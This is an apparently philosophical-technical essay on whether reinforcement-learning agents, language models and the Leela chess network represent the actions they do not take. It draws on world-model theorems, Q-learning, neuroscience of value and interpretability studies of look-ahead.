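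Training without a mask causes a different problem. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent in a corridor that leads to a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing useful, so training lowers its score. Because the network uses the same weights everywhere, the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has never visited. By the time the agent arrives, the one action it needs may have a negligible probability. They prove that this suppression can be exponential. An entropy bonus keeps the probability above a minimum, but that minimum depends on the size of the bonus, the largest possible reward and the weight given to later rewards, not on where the stairs lead. It would therefore be wrong to read the low probability as a low estimate of the staircase's value.

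Zabounidis and colleagues address this by adding a second set of outputs, trained to predict from the agent's observations whether each action is valid. The agent trains with a correct mask and later uses its own predictions instead. In one comparison it scored 43.2 with the predictions and 43.9 with the correct mask. These outputs come much closer to meeting the availability requirement because they concern particular actions, can be wrong, and determine which actions the agent considers. However, they do not quite mark actions as open, because they also class catastrophic actions as invalid, such as walking into lava, even though the agent can take them. An agent with these extra outputs also no longer outputs only action probabilities.

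### What competence at many goals implies

There is a much stronger argument, based on competence across many tasks, that a policy contains information about actions it does not take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is competent at enough different goals determines an approximate world model. Here, "world model" means an estimate of P(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′, for every action and situation. The term can also be used more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people can view even action policies as implicitly containing a world model.

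Their theorem concerns a policy that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the junction, turning right and returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the policy's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have, where δ is the failure rate. The environment must have finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must observe its situation fully and always respond in the same way to the same history and goal. If n is greater than 1, the policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P such that

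|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect, and at most 0.1 if its chance of success is only half the best possible.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a right turn at the junction leads the robot to a sticking door, which it gets through 70% of the time. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then get through the door at most r times in ten attempts, or press a red button and then get through more than r times. A competent robot presses red when r is low and green when r is high. The chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and of at most seven is 0.62, so the best policy switches to green when r reaches seven. From the switch alone, the researcher can infer that the robot gets through the door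 between about 64% and 74% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the range shrinks to about one percentage point.

Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

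Policy-gradient agents usually sample their actions at random, so assuming a deterministic agent would exclude them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops this assumption, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Some such limit is needed because, in the bets, a robot that tossed a coin to choose its button and then made its ten attempts at the door would succeed half the time whatever the door was like. Its failure rate would be at most one half even if it knew nothing about the door. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choice and requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals.

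None of these results covers the small agent with three logits, which takes no goal as input. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that long-range goals are also essential. If an agent is optimal only at goals that its very next action must achieve, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, whether that action works 90% or 20% of the time.

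Competence can also be patchy. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic policies that choose actions based only on the present situation and the goal. It proves that, for any fixed limit on the failure rate, every such policy that is not optimal will exceed the limit at some depth. The paper instead certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and notes that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics that do not matter to their tasks. This is a difficulty for the view that a policy represents its options, because an agent usually does not choose actions it never needs. If none of the goals that the robot can achieve involves the right-hand passage, its success is no evidence that it knows where the passage leads.

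### Whether the model belongs to the agent

A sceptic can argue that what an observer can extract from the policy need not be represented for the agent. Similarly, a forester can read past droughts from a tree's rings, though the tree does not represent droughts to itself.

This reply works well against some earlier results. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that this theorem would count even a policy that always takes the same action as a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, but it shows only that an observer can interpret an agent that performs a regulation task as having a model, which might also be true of a thermostat.

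The theorem of Richens and colleagues is harder to dismiss in this way, because the observer does not supply the answer. Their procedure uses only the agent's choices, and its output matches the true transition probabilities. The policy must therefore contain that information, just as the tree carries the marks of past droughts.

It does not follow that the agent has a state about the right turn when it goes left. A robot could be controlled by an enormous table, like Block's conversation machine, in which someone who knew the maze had entered the best action for every situation, goal and stage of progress. The extraction procedure depends only on which actions follow which goals, so it would recover the same model from the table as from a network. But when this robot reaches the junction on its way to the exit, it looks up a single entry, "left". An observer could learn about the right turn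 only from the entries for other goals, many of which are "right". The theorem is therefore compatible with a system that fails the content requirement every time it goes left. Richens and colleagues say that they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

A defender can reply that nobody trains tables of this kind. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a network of realistic size could not store a separate answer for each. The most compact competent network may store each fact about the maze once and use it for many goals, including those for which the robot goes left. This seems likely, but it is a conjecture that the theorem does not establish. A network might also save space by ignoring the right-hand passage whenever the goal lies to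 the left. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes the related point that there may be a compact model of what happens when an agent follows its usual policy but no compact model of what would happen if it did something else.

Nayebi reveals more about the agent's internal state by considering agents that cannot see everything relevant. Suppose the robot passes a sign that reads "flooded on the right" and then reaches a junction that looks the same whether or not the sign was there. If it has to bet on what would happen after a right turn, and does well on average, its memory must differ between the two cases. The robot then has an internal state that carries information about the result of going right, even if it goes left. However, Nayebi's theorem guarantees this only for distinctions that the tasks test, and here the bet is explicitly about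 the right turn. The theorem also doesn't show that the same memory affects which way the robot turns when there is no bet.

If a network did use such a model at the junction, it would also meet much of the availability requirement on Pereboom's reading. The model includes the probability that selecting a right turn would get the robot into the passage, and that probability can be wrong.

Even with a perfect transition model, the robot could not always work out what would have happened if it had turned right on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities do not, in general, determine this. Suppose the left and right doors each stick three times in ten. The transition probabilities would be the same whether the doors stick on the same days or on different days. A robot that has just found the left door stuck may therefore know that the right door usually opens, but not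 whether it would have opened today. The robot does not need to know this to choose between the doors, since it has to choose before either one sticks.

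## A network that estimates the value of every action

A policy-gradient agent may make an action less likely without learning anything about what the action would lead to. Q-learning agents more plausibly represent the actions they do not take, because they learn a value for each action. The best-known of these agents is the deep Q-network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

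### How Q-learning sets the values

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described in a 1992 paper, usually counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount, γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. The method relies on the Bellman equation, which states that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. When the agent takes action a in situation s, earns a reward r and arrives in situation s′, Q-learning moves its old estimate towards that sum:

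Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here η is the learning rate and max_a′ Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new estimate and the old one.

Suppose the left-hand passage at the robot's junction gives a reward of 1 at the second step, and the right-hand passage gives 5 at the fifth. Neither passage branches, and the trip ends at the reward. With a discount of 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right is worth 0.9⁴ × 5, or about 3.28. The robot learns these values backwards from the reward. If every estimate starts at zero and the learning rate is 1, the first trip down the right-hand passage changes only the value of the last step, to 5. The second trip changes the value of the step before it to 4.5. The value of the right turn reaches 3.28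 on the fifth trip, and from then on a robot that always takes the highest-valued action turns right.

If the robot keeps its values in a table, these trips do not change the value of turning left, whereas REINFORCE would have changed the probabilities of both turns.

Suppose someone removes the reward from the right-hand passage overnight. The stored value is still 3.28 the next morning. The robot turns right, finds nothing, and lowers only the value of the last step. It makes five wasted trips before the zero reaches the junction, and turns left on the sixth. A person who had watched the reward being removed would go left at once. Experimenters use this difference in tests of outcome devaluation.

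A table is impractical for a video game because it would need separate entries for every sequence of screens. Mnih and colleagues used a neural network instead. Its input was the last four frames in greyscale, and it had one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Some earlier networks took the action as an input and had to run once for each action, but this one produced all the values in a single run. Code outside the network then picked the action with the highest value. During training the agent also acted at random, all the time at first and later a tenth of the time, which gave it evidence about actions it rated poorly. The agent outperformed all previous methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

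### Estimates that can be wrong

The stored 3.28 is accurate if the robot would earn that much discounted reward, on average, by turning right and then choosing as well as possible. Adding 1,000 to both action values wouldn't change the robot's choice, just as adding it to both logits wouldn't, but it would make both estimates badly wrong. The 0.9 for turning left can be accurate or inaccurate in the same way, even when the robot turns right.

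The agent also uses these values in a way that suits estimates of how good each action is. If a researcher raised the value of the left turn to 4, the robot would turn left, which would be the right choice if a left turn really were worth 4. During training, the size of a value matters as well as its rank, because the highest value at the junction helps set the values of the moves that lead there.

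A later paper on the deep Q-network, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), gives an example from Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle up or down to hit a ball. As the agent starts moving the paddle up towards the ball, the value of "up" stays high, but the value of "down" falls to −0.9. Pressing "down" at that point would lose the ball and bring a reward of −1, so the estimate is fairly accurate, even though the agent presses "up" instead and scores.

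Training produced the −0.9 by repeatedly reducing the gap between the network's estimates and what followed, and the agent uses this number to choose. That makes it a good candidate for a representation on Shea's account. It might count as one even on Dretske's theory, because it depends on where the ball and paddle are now.

Action values can also be badly wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying actions itself. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), value functions in this setting are usually used to address the counterfactual question of "what would happen if the agent took action a" in a given situation. The record contains only some of the possible actions, so the network has to extrapolate for the others. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) warns that these estimates may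 be arbitrarily bad.

The estimates tend to be too high because Q-learning takes the highest of several. Suppose three actions are each worth 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The errors average zero, but at least one estimate is too high seven times in eight, so the highest estimate averages about 1.38. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point in general form. The inflated value then raises the estimates for earlier situations. According to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), an agent that could act would try the overrated action and correct the error, but an offline agent cannot.

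This can badly distort the agent's preferences. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined tasks in which actions vary continuously in size. The recorded actions averaged between 0.6 and 0.8 of the largest possible size, but the network almost always gave the highest values to actions at the edge of the feasible range, where it had no data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as difficult and suggests learning from actions whose values the agent is less uncertain about.

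Someone who thinks that action values represent options can call these failures misrepresentations, since the network overrates an untried action and the agent chooses it for that reason. A sceptic could reply that if nothing ever connected the number to the action's consequences, it is noise and not a false estimate. But the network produced the number by applying what it had learned from other actions and situations, in which its outputs did track reward. The number therefore looks more like a false estimate than like noise, at least when the untried action resembles the recorded ones.

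### What a single number leaves out

An action value still gives very little information about what would happen. The right turn would also be worth 3.28 if it led to a reward of 4.05 at the third step, or if it gave the robot an even chance of receiving 6.56 immediately or nothing. Mnih and colleagues call their method model-free because it does not estimate how the game works. They also counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, so their network could not distinguish a large gain from a small one.

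This explains the five wasted trips. No state of the robot represents that there is a reward at the end of the right-hand passage, so learning that the reward is gone doesn't contradict anything the robot represents at the junction. A defender can answer that some information about what would follow is enough to meet the outcome requirement, and that expected reward is the information a reward-seeking agent most needs. On that reading, the deep Q-network barely meets the requirement.

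A network that estimates action values does worse at representing which actions are available. In noughts and crosses, it gives values to occupied squares too, and masking those squares would not correct their values. Letting the agent try impossible moves doesn't help either. Suppose someone bricks up the right-hand passage, and a robot that tries to turn right stays at the junction and loses a step. Q-learning will eventually value the right turn at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because the best the robot can do afterwards is turn left. This value is accurate, but the turn would have the same value if the passage were clear and had a reward of 1 at the third step. The robot therefore has no state that marks the turn as open or closed.

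Nothing marks the turn as the robot's own either, though Perry's weather example suggests that a robot alone in a maze may not need such a marker. If the code that picks the highest value counts as part of the agent, then the deep Q-network arguably represents its unchosen options on the middle position. It does not represent them on the demanding position.

### The dispute about values in the brain

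Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about animals and people. Many think the brain assigns a value to each option and then compares the values, and they have found activity that seems to fit this view. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, while others tracked which juice the monkey chose or how much the chosen juice was worth. A cell that tracks the value of apple juice can still carry information about that value when the monkey picks another juice. Electrical stimulation of the region can also bias the choice.

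Boorman, Behrens and Rushworth (2011), in *Counterfactual Choice and Learning in a Neural Network*, looked specifically for signals of unchosen options by scanning people's brains while they chose among three alternatives. Activity in the lateral frontopolar cortex and two other regions tracked the evidence for the best unchosen option, but not the evidence for several unchosen options. A deep Q-network computes a value for every action, however poor, whereas the people in the study seem to have kept track of the alternative they were most likely to need next.

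*Learning: Not Just the Facts, Ma'am, but the Counterfactuals as Well* (2011) is a commentary on an experiment by Abe and Lee in which monkeys played a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal rewards against a computer. The monkeys adjusted their play to the rewards they would have won with other moves, and cells in two frontal areas responded to those rewards. In one area, the response also depended on the direction the monkey moved its eyes, which suggests that this area linked a missed reward to a particular action.

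Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that much of this evidence does not show that brains choose by comparing values. They define value as the worth of an item on a single scale that applies to everything from food to free time, which differs from the expected future reward that Q-learning estimates. They accept that brains can compute such values when necessary, but doubt that brains usually do. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to work out what either is worth, because they can choose according to whether they are thirsty or need to travel. People can also consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale could produce. Brain activity that rises with value may instead reflect attention, vigour or a planned movement. Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly which action to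 take, much as a policy-gradient agent does.

They warn against inferring stored values from sensible choices, but their argument still leaves room for represented options. One alternative they discuss is the priority heuristic, in which a person compares options along one dimension and moves on to the next only if the first does not decide the matter. That person assigns no overall value to either option but must still have information about both. Only direct policy learning could do without states about the options, and even it may involve them.

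Causal experiments have not settled the dispute. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that damaging or inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex had conflicting effects on choice in earlier work, and that several other regions also carry value signals. The title of *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) states one negative result. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which the animal can use to predict outcomes. If they are right, the robot with its value estimate of 3.28 cannot represent a task in this way.

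### Value-like signals in language models

A language model outputs token scores, not action values, so any action values it has must be in its activations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict the next token. In their main task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again to earn a reward. It played 30 rounds, the first seven at random, with the results so far in its prompt. Its weights did not change, so any learning had to happen in its activations as it read those results.

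Demircan and colleagues found that a Q-learning program fitted the model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few active features. Some features correlated with the program's action values. Another, a little under halfway through the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the program's temporal-difference error. When they set this feature to zero, the model earned less and behaved less like the Q-learning program. Setting the feature least related to the error to zero did not make the model's behaviour less like Q-learning.

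This is good evidence that the model uses something like a temporal-difference error when it learns from rewards, but weaker evidence about unchosen options. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the feature switched off in the experiment tracked errors, not the value of a turn the model didn't take. In a second task, the model read the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid and predicted the next one. Features again correlated with action values, but the actions were the other agent's. A model could use the same mechanism to follow another agent's options without representing any as its own.

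More recent work has found other kinds of value signal. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to estimate the chance that a model would eventually answer a problem correctly, and found that the probes needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Silencing the most important 1% in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. These neurons concern the model's prospects in its present situation, and a robot might know that its prospects at the junction are good without knowing what either turn would bring.

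Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closer to finding a separate value for each option. They had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, calculated a score for each task from many such choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the scores of new tasks. The probe also defines a direction in the model's activations. The researchers added this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task then ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

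Lowering the signal for one task could also determine which task the model chose, at least when both were harmless. The model therefore seems to have a state tied to each task, including the one it rejects, and to use those states to choose. But the prompt named both tasks, so the experiment does not show that the model evaluates options it has to generate itself.

It is also unclear whether the signal is about doing the task. The same probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, likewise found that many kinds of evaluation fall mostly along one internal dimension. The state may therefore be closer to general approval of a piece of text than to an estimate of an action's consequences.

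A network can contain a value signal that has little effect. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) gave four models 144 two-player games with two actions for each player. They calculated how much higher one action's payoff would be than the other's if the opponent chose at random. Probes could decode from every model's activations which action this comparison favoured. The probes did not detect the same comparison for the opponent above chance, so the signal did not cover both players' payoffs.

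However, the strength of the internal signal reliably predicted choices beyond what the payoffs predicted in only one model, a version of Qwen2.5 with further training to follow instructions. The effect was about five percentage points for each standard deviation of the signal. The version without that training made almost identical choices, and its activations also contained the information, but the signal did not reliably predict its choices in this way.

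## A chess network that looks ahead without searching

A deep Q-network reduces everything that might follow an action to one number. A program that searches works out some of those consequences before it moves. This makes it the clearest case of a machine that represents actions it does not take. Chess engines are a well-studied example, and several researchers have examined what one engine still computes when its search is turned off.

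### How a tree search treats each move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same design, combine a neural network with a search. The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For every legal move a in a position s, it stores three numbers. The prior, P(s,a), is the probability the network's policy assigns to the move. The visit count, N(s,a), is the number of times the search has explored the move. The value, Q(s,a), is the average evaluation of the positions explored after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

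Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela uses these numbers. Each round of the search starts at the top of the tree and, in every position it comes to, follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When a round reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss there, and the search averages the result into the value of every move on the path. It flips the sign at each step, since a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

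Suppose that c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from the current position. A quiet rook move has a prior of 0.7, 79 visits and a value of 0.2. A pawn move has a prior of 0.25, 20 visits and a value of 0.1. A knight sacrifice has a prior of 0.05, one visit and a value of 0. The formula scores the moves at about 0.33, 0.28 and 0.38, so the search explores the sacrifice next, although the policy rated it lowest. If the next position is worth 0.9, the sacrifice's value rises to 0.45 and the search soon returns to it, but if it is worth −0.9, the value drops to −0.45 and the search goes back to the rook move.

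In the second case the engine will probably play the rook move, but it still has a record of the sacrifice and the positions that would follow. That record can be wrong, and it helps explain the choice. The engine therefore meets the content, outcome and use requirements about as clearly as a machine could.

Availability is more doubtful, because code that follows the rules of chess lists the legal moves, and that list, like the masks in strategy games, can hardly be wrong. The search does better on ownership than one might expect of a chess program, because it flips the sign of the evaluation at each step and so treats the opponent's replies differently from the engine's own moves.

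### The network on its own

Leela's policy network can also play without a search, by choosing the move with the highest probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, though Sandmann and colleagues put the count at about 95 million. This version processes each position only once, yet it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

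This Leela network was trained to match the share of visits that an earlier model's searches gave each move, so the probability it gives an unplayed move predicts how much a search would explore that move. That makes the probability more informative than the leftover probabilities of a small policy-gradient agent. But a network could make such predictions without looking ahead, by recognizing patterns such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

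Leela's layout makes it possible to check whether the network looks ahead. Leela is a transformer, like most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The logit of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares involved in them.

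The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

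For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that greatly affected the network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching on the original board, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the winning move.

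In layer 10, overwriting the activations at the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. The decision to move the knight therefore depends heavily on activations at a square that matters only because of what the rook will do there later.

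The information also has to get from h4 to g6, where it can affect the knight move's logit. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads. One head, L12H12 (the twelfth in layer 12), often has a strong link from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Deleting that link cut the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the head's 4,095 other links together had a much smaller effect.

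Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network thus seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

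A probe given the first move's landing square identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The other experiments make it likely that the network uses this information.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, where the researchers expected to find it, but they do not show how common it is in ordinary ones. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

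Jenner and colleagues also point out that they tested look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether the network compares lines. This limit is crucial for unchosen options, because the rook move to h4 is part of the line that the network goes on to play, not an alternative to it. If the maze robot worked out where the left-hand passage led before turning left, it would be looking ahead too, but it might still have no state that represents turning right.

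### Two good lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for states about a second line. Cruz filtered about four million Lichess puzzles for those where the same network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3. After each first move, the network also had to give at least 0.7 to one reply and at least 0.7 to one third move. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, and that solution could not end in checkmate, because the network seems to process checkmates differently. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. This left 609 puzzles.

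Cruz altered each board in a way that made the first moves of both lines, A and B, worse, then overwrote one square's activations at a time. Overwriting the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, which is unsurprising because the logit for B's first move depends directly on that square. Overwriting the landing square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too, and the same was true with the lines reversed. Information about how line B would continue therefore affected whether the network started on line A.

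It is hard to say how strong this effect is, because Cruz presents it in graphs for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles and gives no average sizes like the 1.88. Cruz does describe the effects as smaller than those in puzzles with one good line, partly because the network divides its probability between the two moves. In half to two-thirds of the puzzles, it also noticeably favoured one of them.

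A's probability can rise even if nothing inside the network compares A with B. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.45 and the other moves share the remaining 0.10. If damage to line B lowers B's logit by 1 and changes nothing else, softmax moves the probabilities to about 0.63 for A and 0.23 for B. A gains only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cruz's results for L12H12 fit this explanation, since the head seemed to carry information back along each line separately, with no links between them.

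A network can represent an option without searching in the narrow sense of weighing lines against each other internally, which this network does not do. If information about where a move leads helps set that move's score, and the choice depends on how the scores compare, then the network uses that information to choose. A deep Q-network also computes its values side by side and leaves the comparison to a later step.

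A study of a newer Leela network, BT4, also suggests that the lines are largely separate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation down into features, many of which correspond to something a chess player would recognize. In each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves. The two sets shared about 7% of their features on average, and under 2% when the network strongly favoured one move. Switching off a feature also affected later features behind the same move much more than those behind the other move.

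One of their positions shows in more detail how the network treats a move it would not play. White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture, so a program that always played the most probable move would miss the mate. A black rook on f7 protects the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from protecting h7. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook protects, including g7 here. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected both squares, the probability of the queen capture dropped to 9.3%, as it should, because a rook that protected h7 could take the queen.

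This is direct evidence for the use requirement, though it comes from one position. When the researchers changed information that bears on an unplayed move, the move's probability changed as that information would warrant. The evidence for the outcome requirement is weaker. Whether a rook protects h7 is a fact about the current board, and the network may have learned to favour queen captures on unprotected squares near the enemy king. That would not require any state about the position after the capture.

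A similar doubt applies to the longer lines. Cruz found that the fifth move in a line usually affected the choice of the first, and that even the seventh had a small effect, but accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But even pattern matching would give the network information about the future if a pattern included the square where a rook will land two moves later and what the rook could do there.

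### Winning moves that the network drops

Cruz noticed that L12H12 often linked the squares of a puzzle's winning line even when the network chose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues studied such failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They read a policy from each layer by removing what the later layers contribute and passing the result through the network's usual output stage. This shows which move the network would have favoured if its computation had stopped at that layer.

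In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice. Before the first layer, the most probable move is a queen move, at 24%. Later a queen check reaches 49%, then a rook move reaches 52%, and the final output gives the sacrifice 88%. The 24% appears before any information has passed between squares, so it cannot depend on what the queen would meet at its destination. Although the sequence resembles a player going through candidate moves, a high probability at an early layer is no better evidence that the network represents an option than a high probability at the end.

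Sandmann and colleagues then collected 8,648 puzzles they call "forgotten", in which the winning move was the most probable at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The network gave every later move in the winning line a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could find the rest of the line. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%.

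The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect on the winning move's odds, and probes identified the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. In one forgotten puzzle with a checkmate in two, deleting the single link in L12H12 cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

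The researchers also tested whether look-ahead had helped make the winning move the most probable in the first place. They used puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move was still the most probable just before the last layer. When they deleted the link, the winning move was no longer the most probable in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when they deleted all the head's other links instead. This is the best evidence from Leela about unchosen options, because in these puzzles the network looks ahead along a line that it does not play.

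Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final choice to a learned preference for safe play. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the activations to give less weight to those threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than recover moves the network had already found.

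When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target does not explain the error. Caution presumably helps the network in most games, and it carries over to rare positions where it is a mistake.

### Whether a dropped move was an option

A chess player who sees that a sacrifice wins but plays safe anyway has represented an option and rejected it. There is little evidence that the network likewise registers the dropped move as winning. Besides its policy, the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player to move a 21.6% chance of winning on average. When it was given the position after the winning move, its estimate for the same player rose to 75.6%. A search finds the winning move by evaluating the position that follows it, which the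 network alone does not do before choosing.

The low first estimate does not rule out an internal state that favours the move. Training teaches the network to predict how games end, and Sandmann and colleagues show that its estimate closely matches the results its own policy would achieve, mistakes included. Similarly, a player who knew she was too timid to sacrifice might rate her chances as poor even if she thought the sacrifice would win. The network may contain an estimate that the sacrifice wins, but these experiments do not reveal one.

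The experiments reveal an internal state that represents what would follow a move the network doesn't play, and that makes this move more probable. This meets the content requirement and partly meets the outcome requirement. The network also uses the state, even though it plays a different move. When deleting the link lowers the winning move's probability, the state was raising that probability, but something else outweighed the state's effect. If the deletion had made no difference, the information would have been present but unused, like the robot's tag in the log.

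On the middle position, Leela's policy network probably represents some of the moves it does not play. The evidence covers only strong lines in sharp positions. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, 34 of the 38 legal moves ended up with probabilities between 0.2% and 0.4%. The network computed a logit for each, but the experiments give no reason to think that it represented where each one led.

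The case is weaker on the demanding position. A mask outside the network removes illegal moves, so the network does not make the final separation between open and closed moves. Lin and colleagues did find features in BT4 that are active on squares the player's own knight or bishop can reach. Such a feature could be wrong if, for example, the knight had to stay put to shield the king. Comparing such a knight with a free one would be a good test of whether the network itself marks a move as open.

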